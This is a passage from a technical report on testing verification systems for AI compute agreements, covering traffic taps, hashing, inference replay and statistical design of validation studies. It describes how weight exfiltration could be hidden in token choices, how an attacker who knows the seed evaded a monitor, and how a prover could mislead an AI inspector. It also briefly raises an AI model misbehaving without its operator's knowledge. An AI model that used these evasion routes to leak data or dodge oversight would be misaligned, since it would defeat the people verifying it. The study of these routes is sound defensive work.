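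For the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, *ACVP SHA* (Celi, 2026) lists functional tests, Monte Carlo tests that repeatedly feed outputs back in as inputs, and tests on very large inputs. Researchers proposed the large-input test after finding that validated Apple software went into an endless loop on inputs of about four gigabytes or more. Until then, NIST's hash tests had stopped at 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. A tap that hashed 100 packets of 200 bytes together would exceed that limit, so testers should use groups as large as those the tap will handle in service.

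NIST's list of approved hash functions includes SHA-2 and SHA-3 but not SipHash or BLAKE3, two fast functions that Amodo tried in its experiments. Another disadvantage of SipHash is that the prover would need its secret key to recompute the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve SHA-3 circuits on a chip costing about $4,000 could hash about 410 gigabits a second, so a tap using an approved function could probably be fast enough.

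Algorithm validation checks only the calculation. NIST never receives the product, so the tests would not expose a hidden switch. A second programme validates whole cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that contains the algorithms) against the US standard FIPS 140-3. Neither programme would check whether a tap had sent every packet to the hash function, put the packets in the right groups or delivered the results to the verifier.

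The manufacturer bears most of the cost. NIST charges nothing for algorithm tests, but the consultancy ABI Research roughly estimates in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* that preparation, consultants and the laboratory can easily bring the total above $100,000. Its rough estimate for validating a module is more than $200,000 and 18 to 30 months. In 2026, NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module, depending on the security level, and up to $4,000 more for a complicated case. The laboratory has to pay NIST before the review starts.

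Modules spend much of the time waiting. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in NIST's process and estimated that about 15 people were available to handle them. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module spent at least 341 days in the process before reaching the final stage in May 2026, including 250 days waiting for review. An Amazon module took at least 377 days, according to sec-certs. Both periods are shorter than ABI Research's estimate, but they don't include the laboratory's work beforehand.

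NIST acknowledges that the slow process can force users to choose between the latest security patch and a valid certificate. It is working with several companies to automate parts of the process (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026). For a tap, the parties could reduce the problem by keeping the hashing circuit separate from any software that needs regular updates.

### Certificate Transparency and the flipped bit

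Certificate Transparency is a system of public hash logs that outsiders check continually. A secure website identifies itself to browsers with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the website's real owner may never find out. Chrome and Apple's browsers therefore expect authorities to submit their certificates to public logs, which owners can search. Each log puts the hashes of its certificates into a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root. Independent monitors download the certificates, calculate the root themselves and compare it with the signed one.

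On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter found a mismatch in Yeti2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The root DigiCert had signed for the first 65,569,149 entries differed from the one Cert Spotter had calculated. Google's monitoring found the same problem. Andrew Ayer, who created Cert Spotter, traced it to entry 65,562,066 and gave the details on the logs' public mailing list. The entry's correct hash begins b72ebd in hexadecimal, but the hash in the tree began b62ebd and was otherwise identical, so a single bit had changed from 1 to 0. Ayer thought the most likely cause was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray.

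DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, and it would have had to break SHA-256 to make the entry fit that hash. Google announced that Chrome would retire Yeti2022 on 21 July. O'Brien (2021) stressed in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

Monitors would have raised the same alarm if DigiCert had altered the log to hide a fraudulent certificate. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) explains how he distinguished an accident from tampering. He flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that one of the resulting hashes was in the tree. Nobody knows how to construct false data whose hash differs from a chosen one by a single bit, so the one-bit difference was strong evidence of an accident.

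Testers of an AI verification system could try the same method. If the prover's data produce a hash one bit away from the recorded one, the data are almost certainly genuine and something has damaged the hash. A flipped bit in the stored plaintext is harder to recognize because it changes the entire hash. But a group of 20 kilobytes contains only 160,000 bits, so a computer in the auditing environment could flip each one in turn and check whether the hashes match. Greater damage would still look like deception, so the parties would need to agree on how to tell the two apart.

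Anyone could investigate Yeti2022 because certificates are public. In an AI data centre, only the prover and the auditing environment can see the plaintext. However, the prover recomputes every hash as it arrives, so it should notice such an error at once, while both sides still have fresh records. The parties could let the prover add a signed correction without deleting the original entry. They should also keep the individual hashes, not just the roots. Every root after Yeti2022's bad entry was wrong, which made the whole log useless. Two parties with separate copies of each hash could treat one record as lost and continue.

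The failure caused no trouble for websites because browser rules already required each certificate to carry receipts from at least two logs, so losing one log did not invalidate a certificate. Running two independently built hash processors on the same traffic would give a tap similar protection.

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* later reviewed 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. It attributed two to cosmic rays and only one to a security compromise. Most of the rest came from poor storage design, from logs that accepted certificates faster than they could add them to the tree, or from configuration mistakes. A verifier should expect most mismatches to be honest faults, especially in the first years, even though a state under a treaty would have more reason to cheat than these operators did and the review includes only failures that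 someone noticed.

### Testing the logging pipeline

These failures suggest a way to test the whole path from the tap to the archives. Testers would send known traffic through a working system and then cause faults one at a time. After each fault, they would record how long each party took to notice it, how many records were permanently lost, and whether the logs showed what had happened.

- *Gaps.* The testers remove hashes on their way to the verifier, starting with a single hash and ending with an hour's worth. They also stop the traffic altogether, to see whether the verifier mistakes a quiet period for a broken link.
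- *Reordering.* They swap packets within a group and swap whole groups. They also send some packets twice, as networks routinely do when a packet seems to have gone missing, because the prover's application may log the data only once.
- *Disk loss.* They pull drives from both archives without warning and then challenge records that were on them. In 2022, DigiCert lost further Yeti logs to database failures that it could not recover from, as DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, reported.
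- *Clock drift.* They set the two parties' clocks apart by a millisecond, a second and a minute, and check whether manifest entries still lead to the right hashes.
- *Restarts.* They cut the power at random moments, including the instant after the tap has sent a hash but before the prover has saved the data. Ayer recommends that a certificate log issue no receipt until it has stored the new signed root. If 300 power cuts cause no permanent loss, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 would.
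- *Overload.* They send more traffic than the archive can write. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reported that entries seemed to be missing from another DigiCert log after its database became overloaded.

Testers should also move the archive to a new database and then recheck the old records, which can go wrong long after everyone has verified them. In December 2021, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt reorganised the database behind its Oak 2022 log. The log then returned the wrong timestamp for 370 old entries, and nobody noticed for more than three months (Gable, 2022, *Oak 2022*). Most monitors looked only at new entries. Let's Encrypt's own monitoring tool helped cause the problem, because it resubmitted old certificates as a check and the damaged database accepted them as new.

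Random challenges would probably not have found this fault either. The 370 entries were among some 160 million, so 3,000 random checks would have had less than a 1% chance of hitting one. A scan of all 160 million took under eight hours. The prover should therefore rehash its entire archive regularly, and testers could corrupt a few old records to see how soon the next scan finds them. Let's Encrypt could restore the correct data because Google had kept a copy of the log.

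Another useful test, which needs no deliberate faults, is to have two teams write the grouping and hashing software separately from the same specification, then run both versions on the same traffic. Standard hash tests supply ready-made inputs, so they would not reveal that one team had counted a repeated packet twice while the other ignored it. An hour of 200-byte packets on a full 100-gigabit link would give more than two billion groups to compare, and testers could use even one disagreement to locate a bug or an unclear rule.

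In Cankaya's design, the prover already provides this kind of comparison by recomputing the hashes, but the comparison is much less useful if the prover runs a copy of the tap's code. Separate teams can also misread the same sentence in the same way. The testers should therefore check both versions against the sending machine's list of packets, and include some groups whose correct hashes they have worked out independently.

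## Testing whether the records match the computation

Because a matching hash doesn't show which model wrote an answer, the verifier has to check the manifest by replay. But replay can account only for what models write, and to confirm a claim such as "this cluster ran only inference", the verifier must account for nearly all the outgoing traffic. Auditing software could match a file transfer with a file that the prover had already declared, but it couldn't recompute a chip's temperature or fan speed. For such data, Cankaya and colleagues would rely on rules that limit how much may leave. Testers should report what share of a working site's outgoing bytes can be replayed, what share can be matched with declared files, and what share can be neither replayed nor matched. Cankaya leaves open how much of the traffic engineers could make it possible to account for, since even a single server's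 cable carries a lot of traffic unrelated to training or inference.

### Replaying one answer

To choose the next token, a language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain about 150,000. In a common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i that maximises ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The random numbers all follow from a starting value called the *seed*. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate them, so in principle only one token is correct at each position.

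To replay a chatbot's summary of a contract, a computer in the auditing environment would:

1. load the declared weights and check their hash;
2. feed the customer's request and the recorded summary into the model together;
3. compute the scores at every position in the summary;
4. regenerate the random numbers and find the token that should have won each time;
5. compare it with the recorded token and, if they differ, note how far the recorded one fell short.

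Using the recorded summary as input prevents one mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the computer generated its own summary and produced "must" where the original had "shall", the later words might differ too. The method is also faster, because chips typically process existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as they generate new text, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

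The seed has to come from a source the prover can't steer, such as the jointly generated random numbers the edge device uses for packet headers. Otherwise the prover could encode information in its choice of seed.

### Why an honest replay can differ

Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

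A model's scores come from a huge number of such additions. Different types of chip and versions of the software group them differently. The software may also divide the same calculation differently when the chips are handling a batch of 5 requests instead of 50. Baker and colleagues list other causes of variation, including hardware errors and different levels of numerical precision.

These effects usually change only the last digits of a token's score, so the model still picks the same token. If two tokens are almost tied, however, it may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer can then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times without random sampling and produced 80 different answers.

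### Experiments that tolerate small differences

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a verifier could tell rounding errors from a real change to the model or its settings. They used three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. One was the reference. Four were honest variations, with different GPUs, a different division of the work among chips, or different serving software. In the other four, the team deliberately changed one setting.

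In honest replays, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, the team scored how far the recorded token fell short of the one chosen in the replay, then averaged the scores over many tokens. With 300 tokens, this average almost perfectly distinguished the reference model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits each. A milder shortcut, compressing the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

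Small changes were harder to detect when the honest group included different hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 unless the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover. Some other ways of combining the scores could also detect the change.

The team had to decide which variations counted as honest. One serving program differed from the reference about as much as the compressed working memory did, so they excluded it from the main honest group for that model. This was reasonable in a research paper, and they reported the excluded results separately. In a validation study, the parties should make these decisions before seeing the data, because a broader honest group hides more violations and a narrower one causes more false alarms.

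An honest prover may also fail because of its own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes stopped the model from generating its most likely tokens. Replaying the computation could have exposed the bug, but a verifier would first have seen records that didn't match the declared software.

Rinberg and colleagues asked how much information could be hidden in answers that pass the check. At each position, they counted the tokens a verifier would accept. If it would accept n tokens, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits, so a position with only one acceptable token can't carry any hidden information.

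The researchers tested four open models on 500 prompts from a collection of real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the acceptable token choices could carry less than 0.5% of the information that freely chosen tokens could. At that rate, a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The researchers calculated this limit from ordinary runs in which nobody tried to cheat, and they acknowledge that an adversary might find prompts that leave more choices open.

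The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and about 99% at the higher one.

### An experiment with attacks

Only one of the experiments described here used attacks built to hide data from replay. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a monitor that accumulates evidence across answers. They set it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as honest traffic still resembled the traffic used to calibrate it.

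In all 1,000 simulated sequences of answers, the monitor caught an attacker who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. The table gives the results for the fastest leak of this kind the team tried on each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that didn't match | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Leak, in bits per token | Sequences in which the monitor caught it within 250 answers |
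|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Rounding errors can change which parts a token passes through, and this may be why honest runs of these models differed more. Four models are too few to establish the cause. But many frontier models use this design, so testers should measure them rather than assume that results from simpler models apply.

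The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested Rinberg and colleagues' earlier classifier. It never detected the attacker without the seed, and it raised a false alarm in every honest sequence used for comparison. These errors were partly due to the alarm rule, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to choose because the earlier team had left it to users. Still, the result shows that a low limit on hidden information doesn't guarantee a useful alarm.

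The three studies are not independent, because Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of all three, and Karvonen, Reuter and Rinberg worked on both of the 2025 papers. The later paper is evidence that the group is willing to report faults in its own methods. But the team calibrated the monitor on only 250 honest answers per model, using 125 to define the kinds of mismatch it would count and the other 125 to measure how often honest answers contained them. It also built the 1,000 sequences by resampling a much smaller set of answers. An outside team should repeat the attacks with more data and its own attackers.

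### Exact replay

If every replay matched to the last bit, the verifier would not have to tolerate any differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that exact replay is already possible for most inference. Cankaya ran several families of open models on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using standard serving software without special settings. Repeated runs gave identical results when the model, input, chip type, software, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Cards of the same type from two rental companies also produced identical results.

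The exceptions came from certain routines for models with compressed weights. In these routines, different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the result can't be reproduced from a record of the settings. Operators could avoid those routines.

Software updates will complicate an archive. Switching between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed nothing in Cankaya's tests, but switching between 11.8 and 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. The parties would need to keep every old version and chips that can run it.

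Cankaya wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on ordinary processors, so that verifiers would not need old chips. For one of the two main parts of each layer of Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced every value from four types of NVIDIA GPU. For the other part, it matched all 71 million values compared. The program is slow, but the verifier checks only a sample. By Cankaya's estimates, if imitating the rounding made the work ten times slower, recomputing 3,200 average-length requests a day for a large model would take about 30 server processors.

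These were honest runs by one researcher at MIRI, who also designed the verification system that would use the method. They covered inference on NVIDIA chips but not training, where additions more often happen in an unpredictable order. The program that imitates GPUs does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models. An exact match doesn't confirm every setting in the manifest, because different batch sizes sometimes gave identical results. Testers could deliberately record false settings and measure how often replay reveals each kind.

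Testers should also check whether the manifest records enough. Cankaya's list covers only what affects rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list that includes the version of the software that splits text into tokens, the order of requests and any saved results the server reused. According to the paper, even a complete list does not guarantee an exact match, but it helps engineers find out why a replay failed.

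Another option is to change the software so that its results no longer depend on the batch size. Cankaya reports that an early version reduced output by about 20%, while the AI company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the version in its V4 models. But a verifier could then no longer use the results to detect a false batch size, which might be a sign of undeclared work on the same chips.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces fractions with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. In the developers' own demonstration, two different types of processor produced identical results. But the developers compared the method's speed only with a slow version of their own program, so its effect on speed in a commercial data centre remains unknown.

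### The 40-megabit estimate

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden information model outputs could carry by multiplying the unexplained information per token, b, by the number of tokens each chip produces per second, r, and the number of chips, N:

b × r × N = 0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second.

The figure of 0.1 bits per token comes from work by Rinberg and colleagues. A freely chosen token from Qwen3-30B-A3B's vocabulary could carry about 17 bits. The 0.5% limit reduces this to 0.085 bits, which Cankaya and colleagues round up to 0.1.

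The estimate may be too high for a real site because it assumes that every chip is fully occupied and that the prover controls every answer. But b comes from honest runs of one fairly small model, and it could be higher for a frontier model or with an adversary's prompts. An attacker might also come close to the estimate. The leak of 0.030 bits per token that the monitor missed on the same model would amount to about 12 megabits a second on a cluster of this size, although that experiment used a different detection rule.

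A validation study should therefore measure b for the models and equipment that the agreement will cover, then test how far engineers can reduce it. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take a year instead of just over two days if b fell to about 0.0006. Even then, a small secret such as an encryption key could leak in a fraction of a second.

Exact replay would reduce b to zero for every answer the verifier checks, so a prover who wanted to hide data would have to falsify some answers and hope the verifier didn't check them. Suppose the prover falsified 0.1% of its answers and somehow packed the full 17 bits into every token of those answers. It could send about 7 megabits a second and would need two weeks to transmit the model. If the verifier checked 3,200 random answers a day, the prover would have about a 4% chance of escaping detection on the first day and practically no chance of escaping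 it for two weeks. With approximate replay, however, a small leak can continue in every answer without any single check exposing it.

### Testing the auditing environment

The auditing environment needs its own tests, because a replay is useful only if both parties can trust the computers that run it. If its clusters use different chips, rounding differences alone could make their results differ, even if no one has tampered with them.

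The parties could use the same type of chip in every cluster, make every cluster imitate the original chip's rounding, or control the order of every addition. The Verde system used the last method to get identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU, according to Cankaya's working paper. Whichever method the parties choose, testers should run many thousands of honest records through all the clusters and count the disagreements. At three million records a day, one disagreement per 100,000 would mean withholding 30 verdicts daily.

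Faults that the clusters share are harder to find. Three clusters with different chips would still make the same mistake if they all used the same program to reassemble packets. Testers could plant an error in that program and see whether anything in the environment reveals it. They should also test clusters that differ from each other as much as those in the final design. Cankaya cites an earlier design, SAFER PATH, that depends on physically different processors, but its builders tested a prototype with 30 identical processors on a single chip.

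To test for leaks to the verifier, the prover could place a known secret in the records and give a second team control of the verifier's cluster. The team would try to get the secret out through verdicts, withheld verdicts, or radio and power signals. Testers would also check that nothing from one challenge remains in memory when the next begins.

Tolerating even a few faults can let information leak. If the environment performs 3,000 checks a day and the parties tolerate one failure a day, a malicious cluster could choose which check fails. That choice can convey nearly 12 bits a day, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about three weeks. The environment could reduce the leak by releasing results in large batches, so that the verifier learns only that something in the batch failed.

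The parties also need to know what a disagreement means. If the clusters agree with one another but not with the recorded answer, the prover's records are the first thing to check. If the clusters disagree among themselves, the fault is probably in the auditing environment, and the prover may have done nothing wrong.

Testers could measure how well investigators tell faults from violations. They might prepare 200 failed checks whose causes only the testers know, such as a flipped bit, a wrong software version, a false batch size or a substituted model, and ask investigators to identify each cause. Cankaya's experiments suggest that the size of a mismatch can help. Changing the numerical precision affected the results most, followed by changing part of the model's software and then the type of chip, while batch size mattered less. But a prover might disguise a violation as a common fault,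 so some of the 200 cases should come from people trying to do that.

### Facts and judgements

Some of the questions that the auditing environment has to answer have a definite answer, which makes them much easier to test.

| Question | How the software answers it | What testers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model on the approved list? | It hashes the weights and looks for the hash on the list | The list |
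| Did this model write the answer? | It replays the request | The model that the testers actually used |
| Was this training or inference? | It reconstructs the work | The job that the testers actually ran |
| Was this use forbidden? | It judges the meaning of the text | The opinions of people, who may disagree |

Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and it is the one that AI inspectors would have to judge. For example, a customer might ask an approved model for 200 political posts, each in a different voice. The posts could be drafts for an open campaign or part of a covert one that uses fake accounts. The text might be the same in both cases, so even a perfect reader couldn't always tell which campaign it was for.

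To test an inspector, experts from both parties could independently label the same set of cases. Cases on which the experts disagreed could not fairly count as the inspector's errors, but they would show where the rule needed clearer wording. For the remaining cases, comparing the inspector's judgments with the experts' labels would give rates of missed violations and false alarms. Those rates would apply only to uses similar to those in the set, and new forms of misuse will appear that nobody thought to include.

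The inspector also reads text that the prover may have arranged to mislead it. A prover with a copy of the inspector can privately try different texts until one misleads it. Red teams would need the same access and enough time to run similar tests. Agreement between clusters would not help much, because three copies of one inspector would all be misled by the same text. Exact replay can make an inspector give the same verdict every time, but that verdict may still be wrong.

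People also couldn't easily review false alarms, because the text contains customers' secrets and has to stay in the auditing environment. Any update to the inspector would require a new test. The parties might therefore start with the approved list and use an inspector's judgements only to choose which records to examine more closely.

### Memory checks and zero-knowledge proofs

Cankaya proposes memory checks as an optional second source of evidence. These checks commit the prover to the contents of a server's memory, much as taps commit it to network traffic, and could help reveal hidden work that sends little or nothing over the network. Testers would have to establish whether a check covers all the server's memory, including memory the main processor can't normally read, and whether the prover could change the contents before answering. They would also need to measure how much the checks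 slow down customers' work.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that it had performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. The verifier could check the proof itself instead of relying on clusters inside the prover's building. The calculation would still have to be exactly repeatable, so rounding remains a problem. Testers would have to confirm that the proof refers to the data that the tap hashed and to the approved model's weights. They should also submit false proofs to look for errors in the checking software, since a sound mathematical method can be implemented incorrectly.

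Speed was the main obstacle in the systems that Karvonen and colleagues reviewed in 2025. One, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to produce a proof for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could replace the auditing environment if they become practical.

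## How a validation study would be designed, and how large it must be

Tests of taps, hashes and replay show how well each works separately. A study of the complete system must also measure how often it catches a violation and how often it flags an honest record. Researchers have not settled on a method. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists among its questions how to evaluate verification mechanisms against explicitly defined adversaries.

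A study could have seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The parties fix the claim, the adversary and the pass marks | What would count as success |
| Components | Testers measure the taps, archives and replay software separately | Speeds and error rates of the parts |
| Honest work | The whole chain runs on ordinary work | The false alarm rate and the common causes of faults |
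| Planted violations | Testers insert false records without telling the operators | The sensitivity for each kind of violation |
| Red team | Skilled attackers look for violations that the system misses, and change their approach as they learn | Weaknesses that nobody thought to plant |
| Publication | Testers release the results, including failures | Whether outsiders find mistakes in the study |
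| Retest | Testers repeat the relevant parts after each change | Which results still hold |

### Fixing the claim and the pass marks

Claims about inference are probably the best place to start. When Cankaya posted a version of the working paper on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that each training step depends on the steps before it, so a verifier can't recheck a random sample without using a lot of compute. Cankaya also suggests starting with inference, and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

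The plan must also specify the adversary. Another commenter noted that Cankaya's threat model covers only two groups of people. An AI model might misbehave while its operator follows the rules, and the threat of exposure might not deter it. The parties should decide whether the study covers this case.

For the claim "only approved models were served", the pass marks might be:

- If 0.1% of a day's records are false, the system raises an alarm that day with at least 95% probability.
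- The system flags no more than one honest record in 10,000.
- Inspectors find no working connection out of the pod that lacks a tap.

The plan should also say how to count unclear cases, such as a tap that restarts during a test. The parties could publish a hash of the plan on the first day, so that nobody could quietly change it later.

### How many records the verifier has to check

Suppose a share p of the records is false, and a check that examines a false record exposes it with probability s, the sensitivity. One check on a randomly chosen record exposes a violation with probability p·s, because the verifier has to pick a false record and the check has to work. The check finds nothing with probability 1 − p·s. If the verifier makes n independent checks, the chance that at least one exposes a violation is

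detection = 1 − (1 − p·s)ⁿ.

The table shows the result when one record in a thousand is false (p = 0.1%).

| Sensitivity (s) | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cankaya assumes that every check finds a flaw if there is one, so those calculations correspond to the top row. The verifier needs about 3/(p·s) checks for a 95% chance of detecting a flaw, so halving the sensitivity, s, doubles the number of checks.

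The amount of traffic doesn't appear in the formula. Cankaya considers 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 random checks found nothing wrong, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, after checking only one request in 1.6 million. But 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million requests, so the parties should set p based on the absolute amount of hidden activity that would matter.

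Deterrence may require fewer checks. With p = 0.1% and s = 0.5, just over 210 checks would give a 10% chance of detection, which should deter a state with ten times as much to lose as to gain. Replaying enough records is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, and estimating s is harder.

The formula also covers only recorded activity. If the prover does hidden work in a building without taps, or sends the results out through an untapped cable, the work leaves no false record for the verifier to pick, so random checks cannot detect it, however many the verifier makes.

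False alarms add up in the same way, as in the example of the tap that missed packets. If each check on an honest prover has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of raising at least one. A verifier who made 3,000 checks a day would see about 110 false alarms a year.

### How many trials support an error rate

Suppose testers run n trials and the system never fails. Its true failure rate r might still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when

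r ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in n trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is no more than about 3/n, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no errors. Testers need about 300 error-free trials to show that the rate is at most 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The same rule applies to false alarms, which testers measure with honest records, and to missed violations, which they measure by planting violations in the records.

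One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the parties set a pass mark that allows no failures, they will reject many good systems. Suppose a system raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 trials on average, ten times better than the parties require. It would still have about a 25% chance of raising at least one alarm in 30,000 trials and failing. If the testers instead ran 63,000 trials and allowed up to two alarms, a pass would support the same limit of 1 in 10,000, and this system would pass 97% of the time. They would have to choose the number of trials beforehand, because otherwise a designer could keep adding trials until the result looked good.

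The number of trials grows quickly because each kind of violation needs its own. Testing six kinds on four software configurations, with 300 trials for each combination, takes 7,200 trials. Computers can run most of these automatically. Physical tests, such as installing an extra cable to see whether the guards find it, might take a day each, so the parties may have to run fewer of them and accept a much looser limit.

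The trials also have to be independent, so the testers should spread them over different machines, days and software versions. Thirty thousand replays on one server in one afternoon would show little about how often a software update or a failing chip causes false alarms.

### Components and honest work

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* shows why component tests have to run long enough. A memory wipe is meant to prove that a machine holds no hidden data. The verifier sends a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate a long series of values and fills its memory with them. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations, with a time limit too short for the machine to recalculate any it hasn't stored.

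Amodo's engineers filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive reached that speed at first, but slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling it took about 95 minutes. A tester who measured only the first three seconds would have predicted about four minutes.

Amodo estimates from measurements on NVIDIA H200 hardware that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. Someone still has to confirm these figures on a GB200. Amodo also had to correct its first published results because its wipe-time calculation had left out part of a security requirement. Testers should therefore measure a component's speed with the settings that make it secure.

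Once the components work, the whole chain can run on ordinary customers' requests for several months. The verifier makes real challenges, but nobody relies on the answers. Engineers trace every mismatch to its cause and build a table of how often each kind of fault occurs. The parties will need this table later to decide whether an unexplained mismatch is suspicious.

A limit such as "below 1 in 10,000" is not precise enough for that purpose. To measure a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about a tenth of its value, testers need to see nearly 400 false alarms, which takes about four million checks of honest work. At 3,000 checks a day, the study would take three and a half years, so the auditing environment would have to run much faster during the study than in normal service.

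Updates are harder to test because there are few of them. If the operator updates the software monthly and six updates cause no trouble, the true share of troublesome updates could still be as high as 39%. Testers could learn more by installing dozens of old updates one after another on a spare server.

### Planting violations

A small group of testers would measure the verifier's sensitivity by planting violations. For some requests, they would replace the approved model with another, using test accounts so that no real customer received the wrong service. They would hide this from the operators, who might otherwise handle those records more carefully, and from the verifier's analysts. They could hash the list of planted records before the test so that any later change could be detected.

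If the testers plant violations in one record in a thousand and the verifier makes 3,000 random checks a day, about three checks a day will examine a planted record, so examining 300 would take more than three months. To save time, the testers could first send the planted records straight to the auditing environment. If it exposed 50 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to that kind of violation would be about 40% to 60%. With 3,000 checks and p = 0.1%, the probability of detection would then be between about 70% and 83%.

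A second test would run the whole chain with the usual random challenges. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the system should raise an alarm on about 16 days out of 20. If it raised one on only 8, something between the tap and the verdict would probably be at fault. For example, the random selection might favour some records, or the software might drop alarms before they reached anyone.

Guards who expect a test every hour are more alert than guards who have seen nothing unusual for a year. The testers should therefore plant physical violations rarely and at irregular intervals, even though this gives them fewer trials.

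### An adversary who adapts

These calculations hold only for violations that resemble the ones tested. A prover that looks for weaknesses will choose a different kind, and an average sensitivity can hide a low detection rate for that kind.

Suppose two versions of the auditing software each expose half of all planted records. The first has a 50% chance of exposing a violation each time it checks one, whatever the kind. The second always exposes half of the kinds and never exposes the others. With p = 0.1% and 3,000 checks, the first version would detect any kind of violation with 78% probability. A prover that knew which kinds the second version misses could cheat with no risk. Testers should therefore publish the sensitivity for each kind of violation, and the parties should rely on the lowest figure.

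The prover might also find a way to defeat the system that nobody tested. A red team tries to find it first. The team should have the full design, a copy of the equipment and time to rehearse, because Cankaya expects a hostile state to have all of these. Each time the team succeeds, engineers repair the weakness and the team attacks the repaired version. The testers can report how many weeks of work each success took. If the first took two weeks and the team then spent a year without finding another, the system has clearly become harder to defeat. But that year of attempts is not a random sample, so it can't support a figure such as "95% confidence".

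Testers can still measure how good the red team is. If engineers secretly add ten flaws to the system and the team finds only three, its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that none exist. Testers can also compare two teams that work separately. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the weaknesses the first team found, so it may have found about half of all the weaknesses. That would make 20 in total, and the teams have found 16 different ones, which leaves about 4. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find.

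### Telling a fault from a violation

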